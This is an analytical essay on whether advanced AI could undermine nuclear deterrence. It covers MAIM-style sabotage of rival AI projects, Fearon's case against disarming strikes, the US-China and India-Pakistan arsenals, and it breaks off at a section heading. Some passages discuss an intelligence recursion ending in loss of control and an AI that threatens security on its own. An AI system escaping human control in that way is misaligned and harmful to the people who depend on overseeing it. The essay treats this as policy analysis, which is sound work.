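Suppose a country runs its largest AI projects on one campus, and a rival's satellites show it building twelve smaller sites. The move will take 18 months. The country may have run out of electricity at the old campus, or the Gulf strikes may have made it nervous. It may also be preparing an intelligence recursion and want to make it impossible to stop.

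How much the rival should infer from dispersal depends on how many harmless programmes would also disperse. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the country is preparing a recursion, and believes that 80 percent of countries doing so would disperse. If 40 percent of harmless programmes also disperse, the rival's suspicion should rise to about 18 percent. If states have agreed not to fortify, and count dispersal as fortification, perhaps only 5 percent of harmless programmes would disperse, and the suspicion should rise to 64 percent. If every country follows Mazarr's advice, so that 80 percent of harmless programmes disperse, the suspicion should stay at 10 percent.

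Dispersal is therefore a useful warning under MAIM's agreement. The rival can demand an inspection and, if the dispersing country refuses, sabotage the old campus before the move is complete. But more than a third of the countries it attacked on this evidence would be harmless, and the 18-month deadline would put pressure on it to decide early. Under Resilient Equilibrium or Rideout, dispersal would cause no alarm, and the rival would have less to gain from attacking. But the rival would also have no good way to stop a real recursion, and would have to rely on its own AI and defences to cope with the result.

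If 10 of 100 such countries are preparing a recursion, the rival under MAIM attacks an average of 12.5 countries, including 8 of those 10, and overlooks the other 2. Each mistaken attack counts as a loss of 1, and each recursion that nobody stops counts as a loss of 2. MAIM's total loss is 8.5 if sabotage always works, compared with 20 if the rival never attacks and all 10 recursions go ahead. If sabotage works only half the time, MAIM's loss rises to 16.5. Resilience is then the better policy if the risk of war adds more than 0.28 to the loss from each attack.

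That result depends on how dangerous a recursion is. If an unstopped recursion is 100 times as bad as a mistaken attack, the risk of war would have to add more than 31 to the harm of each attack for resilience to do better. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he would choose a low figure for the recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect a recursion at full speed to end in loss of control, would choose a very high one.

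The country could make the rival's guess easier by dispersing the computers that serve hospitals, banks and other customers while keeping its largest training site in one place and open to inspectors. This would protect much of what its people depend on and leave its most alarming project exposed to attack. The rival would still need some access to the smaller sites, because methods like DiLoCo could let those sites train a model together while exchanging little data.

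## Cities remain hostages behind any AI standoff

A country can copy its models and spread its datacentres over many sites, but it can't move its cities. Whatever the United States and China do to each other's AI projects, each will still have nuclear weapons that can kill millions of the other's people. That would change only if AI gave one side a way to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight. Hendrycks and colleagues fear such a breakthrough, and it is one of their main reasons for expecting sabotage.

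James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks the breakthrough is unlikely. In his September 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI may create new ways to hurt a country's population but won't remove the old one. He applies this argument to superintelligence as well as to today's systems.

### Fearon's argument

Until nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's people. A nuclear missile bypasses the army, so wealth and numbers matter much less. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it stop the North Korean programme. A country that AI had made enormously rich would face the same difficulty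 with any nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile missiles, bombers (some in the air) and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment. However well AI interpreted the sensor data, the attack would still depend on thousands of steps by people and machines, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

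A hypothetical example shows why the lack of testing matters. Suppose the attack has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must work. If each step is 99.99 percent reliable, the attack succeeds 90 percent of the time. If each is 99.9 percent reliable, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Without a realistic test, an attacker could hardly tell these two cases apart. Real attackers would have some backups, which improves the odds, but backups don't help if the same deception works on every sensor.

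An attacker might instead hack the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The defender could also isolate its nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks and protect radio orders with printed tables of random codes.

Fearon considers a perfect defence even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys, and no AI can predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. If a missile shield did work, the other side could smuggle small nuclear devices across the border, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them towards ports in underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worries about American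 missile defences. Fearon, crediting Andrew Lim, notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

These substitutes strengthen Fearon's conclusion but also make it less comforting. A bomb in a foreign harbour would keep the enemy's city hostage, but thieves might find it, or the enemy might find it during a crisis. Fearon accepts that restoring a second strike could be dangerous as well as expensive.

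### Decoys and forged orders

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who doubts that any computer could combine the readings of many sensors into a picture accurate enough for a disarming strike. By Fearon's account, Geist thinks the problem may be beyond even quantum computers, because the attacker has too little information and too many possibilities to sort through.

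The defender can deliberately make this worse. Geist writes of "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as whole systems of illusion that combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of underwater drones that adjust their signatures to pass for missile submarines. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors.

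Suppose a country has 10 mobile launchers and 90 decoys, and its enemy can attack 50 targets. If the enemy can't tell launchers from decoys, its chance of destroying all 10 launchers is about one in 1,700. If better sensors let it rule out half the decoys, the chance rises to 35 percent. The defender can cancel much of that gain by building more decoys, as long as they stay cheap and convincing.

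Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "fog of war machine", but list it among inventions that could undermine nuclear deterrence. Deception can support deterrence, as when a decoy submarine protects the real one, but a forged message from a commander might prevent retaliation or set it off. The Modern War Institute essay warns of deepfakes that imitate people in the nuclear chain of command. Geist's argument is therefore more convincing about finding weapons than about controlling them.

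### The case that AI could end nuclear vulnerability

Hendrycks and colleagues present specific threats to second-strike forces, such as a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can be detected, only as possibilities. But they also expect some weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and Fearon can't rebut that by going through the known methods of attacking those forces.

According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligent systems will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The first country to do this could soon be the only nuclear power, able to demand tribute or annex territory.

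Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether advanced AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal. Warheads and missiles can run on 1950s technology, and they are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Churning seawater also limits the distance from which engine noise can be used to detect a submarine. But an advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

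More recent writers also disagree. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could undo MAD. In 80,000 Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment fellow and a former White House technology official argue that it probably won't.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers narrower military uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Drones could follow mobile launchers while sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain watched for submarines. But a launcher can drive away after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. Horowitz adds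 that the danger will be greater if AI, batteries and communications improve faster than most experts assume.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about who needs to be confident. Fearon asks whether an attacker could be confident that a disarming strike would work, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry that the target couldn't be confident it would fail. Both could be right. If AI gave a first strike a 60 percent chance of success, a sensible government wouldn't launch one, because a 40 percent chance of losing its cities is far too high, but its rival would still feel unsafe.

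They also disagree about how much time the defender would have. Fearon expects the defender to see new threats coming and adapt, partly because putting even a brilliant design into use requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an intelligence recursion to move so fast that there might be too little time to build new submarines or decoys. An attacker would also need time to build Aschenbrenner's billions of drones, and a rival may notice. A purely digital attack on launch orders would give much less warning, so it is the hardest case for Fearon's argument.

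The last disagreement is about inventions that nobody can yet describe. Fearon likens some arguments about AI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defence makes sense, and the only rational policy is to destroy AI research everywhere, including at home. He is right that "anything is possible" can't guide policy. Yet a government that relies on its submarines staying hidden for its survival can't treat the chance of an unknown invention as zero.

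### What this means for sabotage

If Fearon is right, superintelligence is worth less to the country that builds it, and its rivals have less reason to stop it. Goldstein and Salib write that, in that case, a United States that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, but it might lose proxy wars and be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a serious loss of power, but hardly one worth fighting a nuclear war to prevent. A country racing to build superintelligence would also be easier to deter, because it could no longer expect a strategic monopoly.

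Even if a rival's AI project is unlikely to end a government's nuclear deterrent, the government may still have a motive to sabotage it. Suppose the government rates the harm of losing its deterrent at 1,000 and the harm of a nuclear war at 10,000, and thinks sabotage would certainly stop the project but carry a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war. The expected harm from sabotage is then 50, so sabotage is worthwhile if the project has more than a 5 percent chance of ending the deterrent. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 10 percent. Fearon's argument would remove the motive only if it convinced the government that the chance was below the threshold.

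Fearon also doesn't address half of the case for MAIM, since he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. A state that fears a rival will lose control of its AI has a reason to sabotage that AI even if every submarine stays hidden. Because such an AI has no cities to lose, nuclear retaliation can't deter it.

If Fearon is wrong, sabotage protects mutual nuclear vulnerability. Suppose an American AI is about to reveal the position of every Chinese missile submarine. If China sabotaged the project, it would keep its ability to retaliate, and American cities would remain exposed. The sabotage might hurt nobody, but China would be doing it to preserve a threat to kill millions of people, so MAIM looks more like a way to maintain MAD than a humane replacement for it.

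China could instead make its nuclear forces harder to find. Fearon prefers this kind of response, which doesn't require attacking anyone. Sabotage becomes more tempting if the rival's AI is advancing faster than China can build launchers and decoys.

### When leaders believe the arsenal is at risk

Governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations matter more for deterrence than how fast AI is advancing. A government that wrongly believed its arsenal was about to become useless would have the same motive for sabotage as one that was correct. *Against racing to AGI* likewise traces the incentive for preventive war to the belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage.

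Experts in China have already raised the possibility that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. Mueller advises a country that leads the AI race not to oversell what AI will do for its armed forces. But he notes that Washington has relatively little influence on these expectations compared with companies and individuals who attract investment by promising a revolution. Supporters of MAIM have a similar problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone possesses superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and a government that takes the comparison seriously will be more afraid of its rival.

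Fear for its arsenal can also change how a state runs it. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. An insecure state may be more tempted by automated warning or by uncrewed bombers and submarines. He admits there is little evidence yet, but North Korea's behaviour is consistent with his argument. The Modern War Institute essay recounts that in 2022 North Korea announced that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

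Goldstein and Salib expect fear of AI to produce more such measures. Governments might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire unless somebody keeps cancelling them. A weak state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these would help preserve the threat of retaliation, but they would also raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

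Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who had learned to rely on an AI might not overrule it. China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have no agreed definition of keeping a human "in the loop" and no way to enforce one.

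A country that leads in AI therefore has a reason to leave its rival's second-strike forces alone. Horowitz observes that tracking enemy submarines may look attractive to a navy but still make both countries less safe, because a government that loses confidence in its submarines may feel pressure to strike first. Schelling advised buying a distrustful partner a padlock, and the leading country could do something similar by limiting its own submarine tracking and missile defences, which would give its rival less reason to attack its datacentres.

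## Unequal nuclear vulnerability between the United States and China

The United States has faced this choice with China for more than half a century. Its nuclear forces have always been far larger than China's, and for much of that time a surprise attack might have destroyed every Chinese weapon able to reach an American city, but no president ordered one. American officials gave the most thought to attacking in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite those discussions as a precedent for MAIM.

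### Why the United States did not attack in 1964

President John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace his administration's search for ways to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of options that ranged from propaganda, through sabotage and blockade, to using a tactical nuclear weapon on a single Chinese target. The chiefs thought an attack without Soviet approval would probably lead to retaliation and escalation.

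Kennedy therefore turned to the Soviet Union. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test-ban treaty, failed to interest Nikita Khrushchev in joint action. Khrushchev expected a nuclear-armed China to become "more restrained", because in his experience countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest.

Taiwan was keener, and that September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed that the United States help fly commandos to China's nuclear sites. Kennedy wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, were likely to be shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required a large number of flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

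Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did most to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear facilities. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike the United States. He expected China to remain cautious and use its weapons to deter an attack. In a study of direct action finished in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. China would rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States also might not know where all the targets were.

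American analysts assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would make the plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which was producing suitable material by January 1964. Robert Johnson, relying on the same faulty intelligence, described Lanzhou that year as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". Commandos could have destroyed the Baotou plant without touching Lanzhou, the plant that mattered most.

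On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test a nuclear bomb was better than attacking alone and unprovoked. They still hoped for Soviet help, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. Johnson was also weeks from an election and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

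American leaders decided against this attack because they doubted that it would achieve much and feared a conventional war. Nuclear retaliation could not have deterred them, because China had no means of carrying it out. Burr and Richelson conclude that officials who expected a nuclear-armed China to behave cautiously judged the country far more accurately than Kennedy had.

### Retaliation that was possible but not assured

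For decades afterwards, China kept its arsenal small. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted "the rudimentary means of counter strike", and Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that in the long run the weapons were just symbolic. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a specialist in nuclear strategy then at Renmin University in Beijing, interprets "rudimentary" to mean that Nie wanted retaliation to be possible, not guaranteed.

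Wu defines a state as having assured retaliation only if some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack in peacetime and strike back. A state could achieve this with a very large arsenal, a quiet missile submarine always at sea, mobile missiles that never stopped moving, or missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive. China did none of these things and relied instead on "first strike uncertainty", an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons.

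Concealment created much of that doubt. China stored missiles underground, and a state can also place them on the side of a mountain that is hard for an incoming warhead to hit. Wu notes that in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, with no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But Chinese missiles were easier to find than this comparison suggests, because a unit firing the DF-21, a medium-range missile, travelled with six service trucks and could launch only from sites it had surveyed beforehand.

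China's new arsenal did not stop the Soviet Union from threatening its nuclear facilities during fighting on their border, five years after China's first test. Wu concludes that a new arsenal may create too little doubt to deter. The Soviet Union never carried out the threat, though, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it intended to.

According to Wu, Washington and Moscow started to believe in the mid-1970s that China could retaliate, after it deployed the intermediate-range DF-3. China's own leaders were not confident that it could until the mid-1980s, when their missile forces could launch independently. Wu's explanation for this gap is that foreign intelligence agencies can seldom find out whether a deployed missile works, so they assume that it does.

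### How much certainty was enough

A hypothetical example shows how a weak force can deter an attack. Suppose China has 20 missiles aimed at American cities, and each has a 1 percent chance of surviving a US attack and reaching its target. The chance that at least one gets through is about 18 percent. If the United States would gain 50 by disarming China and lose 1,000 if any missile got through, a chance above about 5 percent is enough to deter it, so the 20 missiles suffice. But if a war were already under way and disarming China were worth 500, the chance would have to exceed 33 percent, and the same missiles would fail to deter. With 300 such missiles, the chance would rise to 95 percent, enough to deter an attack in either case.

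The calculation assumes that the missiles succeed or fail independently, but a spy who discovered where China hid them could cause all of them to fail at once.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how many weapons in China's actual arsenal would remain for retaliation after a first strike. It covers a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. An outline of his seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Merits of Uncertainty*, attributes this partly to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons. China also put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival. Storing warheads centrally makes them easier for leaders to control, but slower to use and easier for an attacker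 to trap in storage.

Wu's result makes it hard to argue that a state needs anything like the forces McNamara described in 1967 to avoid being attacked. It is weaker evidence that the threat of uncertain retaliation would deter an attack in a severe crisis. The United States had little reason to launch a nuclear attack on China in 2000 or 2010, so its restraint shows only that a low chance of retaliation was enough to deter a state with little temptation to attack.

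China's leaders were more worried about the future. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) uses "assured retaliation" for the strategy that China pursues, whereas Wu uses it for a capability that China lacked. The paper examines the pressure on this strategy from American missile defences and from conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy nuclear ones. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and such conventional weapons raised the question of whether that promise would still apply if the United States used them to destroy China's missiles.

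Cunningham and Fravel expected China to enlarge its arsenal modestly and leave it somewhat unclear whether it would use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. This ambiguity would discourage such an attack without an expensive arms race. They warned that it could backfire, because Chinese experts thought nuclear escalation much less likely than Americans did. An American commander might therefore attack a nuclear base with conventional weapons without expecting a nuclear response.

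### Should Washington accept vulnerability?

For the United States, accepting mutual vulnerability would mean acknowledging that China can retaliate and no longer trying to change that. Talmadge (2019) writes in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that Washington has long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Chinese experts were suspicious of its silence. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote their complaint that if the United States could not answer "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?", something must be seriously wrong with the relationship.

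Glaser and Fetter argue that the United States should not try to preserve or improve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack. They doubt it could keep much of this ability, because China can make its forces larger and harder to destroy in response. McNamara had given Johnson similar advice about defending American cities against the Soviet Union. Even a partial ability would give both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis, and Chinese leaders might also give officers more freedom to launch. The effort would also convince Beijing that the United States was hostile, which would make a crisis more likely.

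Supporters of damage limitation want to save American lives if deterrence fails. They also worry that China would feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan if it were sure it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Their other main argument concerns allies such as Japan and South Korea, which the United States has promised to defend, if necessary with nuclear weapons. If Japan were losing a conventional war against China, an American president could threaten to use nuclear weapons. But Chinese and Japanese leaders might doubt that threat if China could destroy Los Angeles in reply. The threat would be easier to believe if the United States could first destroy most of the missiles aimed at its cities. Allies who stopped believing such threats might build their own nuclear weapons.

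Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary whom Wu quotes, thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, but that reassuring Europeans took a 95 percent chance. A force can therefore be more than adequate to deter an enemy and still fail to reassure an ally.

Glaser and Fetter expect damage limitation to do little for allies. A president who expected to lose five cities instead of fifty would still have an overwhelming reason not to start a nuclear war over another country's territory, which supports their view. A damage-limitation capability would reassure allies most if it were nearly perfect, but China would then also have the most reason to fear a first strike. Elbridge Colby's 2026 review puts less emphasis on damage limitation, which would bring American policy closer to Glaser and Fetter's advice.

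### The two arsenals in 2026

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in July 2026 and was making more. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated that China had warheads numbering in the low 200s. China is thought to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. The United States had 5,177 warheads in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025), more than eight times as many, although that figure includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

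The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its reports no longer include an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Even 1,500 would be less than half of the current American stockpile, which excludes retired weapons. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's expansion will lead to parity.

Such forecasts deserve caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted over 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon later reported. More recent errors have been underestimates. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of America's strategic nuclear forces, as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

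The most visible part of the expansion is the 320 new silos that China began building in three desert fields in 2020. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, but they had to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos to reproduce the Pentagon's warhead count.

### Why China is building more

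The most common explanation for China's nuclear build-up is that China feared losing its ability to retaliate after a first strike. *Raising the minimum*, from the think tank Defense Priorities, notes that a small arsenal can tempt an opponent to try to destroy it in one blow. American missile defences, better sensors and accurate conventional weapons made China's old force look less safe. In 2019, before the silo fields existed, Talmadge judged that China was improving its force largely to help it survive an attack.

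The silos only partly fit this explanation. At the 90 percent success rate that Lieber and Press estimate for an American submarine-launched warhead, an attack with one warhead per silo would leave about 32 of the 320 silos intact. Two per silo would leave about three, but would use 640 warheads, and the attacker would have to hit empty silos too if it couldn't tell which were loaded. So the silo fields greatly increase the number of warheads needed for a disarming strike, but don't make one impossible. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's reliance on silos leaves its forces much more vulnerable in the near term than one would expect from the numbers.

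China could also protect its silo-based missiles by preparing to launch them on warning of an attack. *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reported that Chinese military writers were urging this policy, at a time when China had about 250 warheads. The Pentagon believes that China is now moving towards it, and counts five Chinese early-warning satellites. In a 2021 exercise, Chinese commanders told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes, and its leader ordered a simulated launch on the spot instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this does not prove a change of policy, since China may only want the option of launching quickly in a crisis.

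Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Beijing thought China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine American confidence. On this account, a large arsenal is useful even if China could already retaliate with the old one, because it changes how Washington treats China in peacetime. Zhao also reports that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy.

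Some Americans suspect a more aggressive purpose. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) that better missiles, varied warheads and improved surveillance could give China options for limited nuclear attacks as well as a secure second strike. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the accurate DF-26 missile would be well suited to delivering them. Such weapons would be more useful for threatening an American base in a war over Taiwan than for retaliating for an attack on Beijing.

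These motives can coexist. China's fear for its second-strike capability explains the early-warning satellites and longer-range submarine missiles well, but it cannot easily explain low-yield weapons. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how large a force it would consider safe. The expansion has already gone well beyond the modest growth that Cunningham and Fravel expected.

When China doubted it could retaliate, it first hid its missiles and made them mobile, which gave the United States little new to fear. Building hundreds of silos and preparing to launch faster are more alarming, because American planners see more weapons that could reach their country and a Chinese false alarm becomes more dangerous. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that a larger arsenal might make China's leaders less worried about losing it, and so less likely to overreact in a crisis.

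## India and Pakistan, and arsenals that are hidden or undeclared

China faced a stronger rival, hid its nuclear weapons and promised never to use them first. Pakistan is also the weaker side, but it threatens to use its weapons early. India has much stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan wants it to fear that a large invasion would bring a nuclear response. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and they have fought each other since. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts only three cases of serious, deadly hostilities directly between nuclear states, two of them between India and Pakistan.

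### Three nuclear postures

Narang (2010) argued in *Posturing for Peace?* that having nuclear weapons matters less than a state's posture, meaning what it has prepared its weapons to do and how it threatens to use them. The Arms Control Association quotes his definitions of three postures among regional powers. Under a catalytic posture, a state tries to make a superpower intervene on its behalf. Under assured retaliation, it threatens certain nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack.

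In Narang's account, Pakistan had a catalytic posture in the late 1980s, hoping that signs of nuclear preparation would bring in the United States, and changed to asymmetric escalation in 1998. India kept to assured retaliation throughout, so he could compare how it behaved under each Pakistani posture. He concluded that asymmetric escalation deters conventional war best. But in a scholarly roundtable on his later book, held by H-Diplo/ISSF, he warned that this posture's success "may encourage states to adopt this strategy" despite the higher risk of inadvertent nuclear use. Krepon (2015) accepted most of the analysis but objected that every posture sends mixed messages and hints at all three.

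*India's Counterforce Temptations* (Clary and Narang, 2019) describes how the two threats developed. After terrorists attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its whole army for the first time in 30 years but did not invade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, boasted, "We defeated our enemy without going to war." In January 2003 India published a summary of its nuclear doctrine, pledging not to use nuclear weapons first but to retaliate massively for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere.

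The Indian army planned quick, limited invasions of Pakistan under an idea known as Cold Start. But when gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh did not order one, because an attack painful enough to deter Pakistan might provoke a nuclear response. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a very short-range missile that could deliver a nuclear warhead against an invading army.

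The Nasr missile exposed a weakness in India's promise of massive retaliation. If Pakistan used one against Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, few people would expect India to kill millions of civilians in return. If India replied with a single small strike instead, Pakistan could still destroy an Indian city with its long-range missiles.

### India's interest in a disarming strike

Clary and Narang argue that some Indian officials want to escape this dilemma by destroying Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons, of which there were perhaps several dozen. India could then use its stronger army without fearing for its cities.

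Their evidence includes statements by Indian officials. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 of a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy was about to launch. He added that if Pakistan used a battlefield nuclear weapon, India would be free to carry out a "comprehensive first strike". B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, openly favoured abandoning the promise not to strike first. In November 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked, "why should I bind myself?", though he said he was speaking only for himself.

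The rest of the evidence is India's capabilities, few of which it would need if it only wanted to retaliate against cities. In 2003 its best satellite could distinguish objects about 6 metres across. By 2018 its best could distinguish objects less than 1 metre across, which is enough to tell one type of missile from another. India had also acquired long-range drones and very accurate missiles, and was working on missile defences and missiles with several warheads. Former officers told Narang that some weapons were ready to launch within minutes.

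Clary and Narang nevertheless doubt that a disarming strike would work. If India destroyed 90 percent of Pakistan's long-range weapons, about five might remain, and India's missile defences would have to stop them all. If each interception had an 80 percent chance of success, India would have only a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. India's defence research agency has claimed a success rate of 99.8 percent, which would raise that chance to 99 percent, but Clary and Narang find the claim hard to believe. Pakistan could also disperse its aircraft in a crisis. India might then need nearly 100 warheads to cover every suitable airfield, but it had 130 to 140 in total and also needed them to deter China.

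They consider two other explanations for what India has built. Its scientists may be developing whatever technology allows, or its officials may be bluffing to make Pakistan spend more. They find both less likely because India is too poor to keep funding expensive weapons that serve no purpose. A paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls their evidence circumstantial but worth taking seriously. According to War on the Rocks, other critics questioned whether India was changing its strategy, whether it had the necessary forces, and whether such a change would be dangerous.

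Retired officials' opinions and multipurpose satellites cannot reveal India's war plans, but Pakistan still has to prepare for a possible Indian attack on its nuclear forces. An American study from the 1950s found that moving bombers to the edges of a base cut the share lost in a 40-kiloton explosion from 80 to 22 percent. Pakistan could also send aircraft to other airfields and keep its missiles moving, though this might make it easier for militants to steal a warhead. Its submarines would be hard to find at sea, but India would have a reason to attack them in port at the start of a war.

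Pakistan has also tested the Ababeel, a missile with several warheads meant to overwhelm Indian defences. Like other missiles of this kind, it is a tempting target for a first strike.

The pressure to fire early would be greatest once a war seemed likely to turn nuclear. If Pakistan expected India to respond to a single Nasr launch with a disarming strike, it would have a reason to launch its long-range missiles as well, before India destroyed them. India could foresee this and strike before Pakistan fired even one Nasr. This is Schelling's burglar problem again, with less time to think, because missiles can travel between the two neighbours in minutes.

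### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers, many of them posing as militants, occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but it ordered its air force not to cross the line and did not invade Pakistan elsewhere. Pakistan did not extend the war beyond Kashmir either.

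By early July Indian troops had retaken important heights. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw after meeting President Bill Clinton. Bruce Riedel, an American official who attended, later wrote that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised. Pakistani officials have denied any such preparations.

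Kargil counts against the idea that nuclear weapons prevent any attack on their owner, since Pakistan seized land from a state that had tested them a year earlier. Indian officials concluded that Pakistan had felt safe doing this because it had its own bomb. Fear of nuclear war was probably one reason India stayed on its side of the Line of Control. But India also gained foreign sympathy by staying there, and it was winning without a wider war.

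### Balakot, 2019

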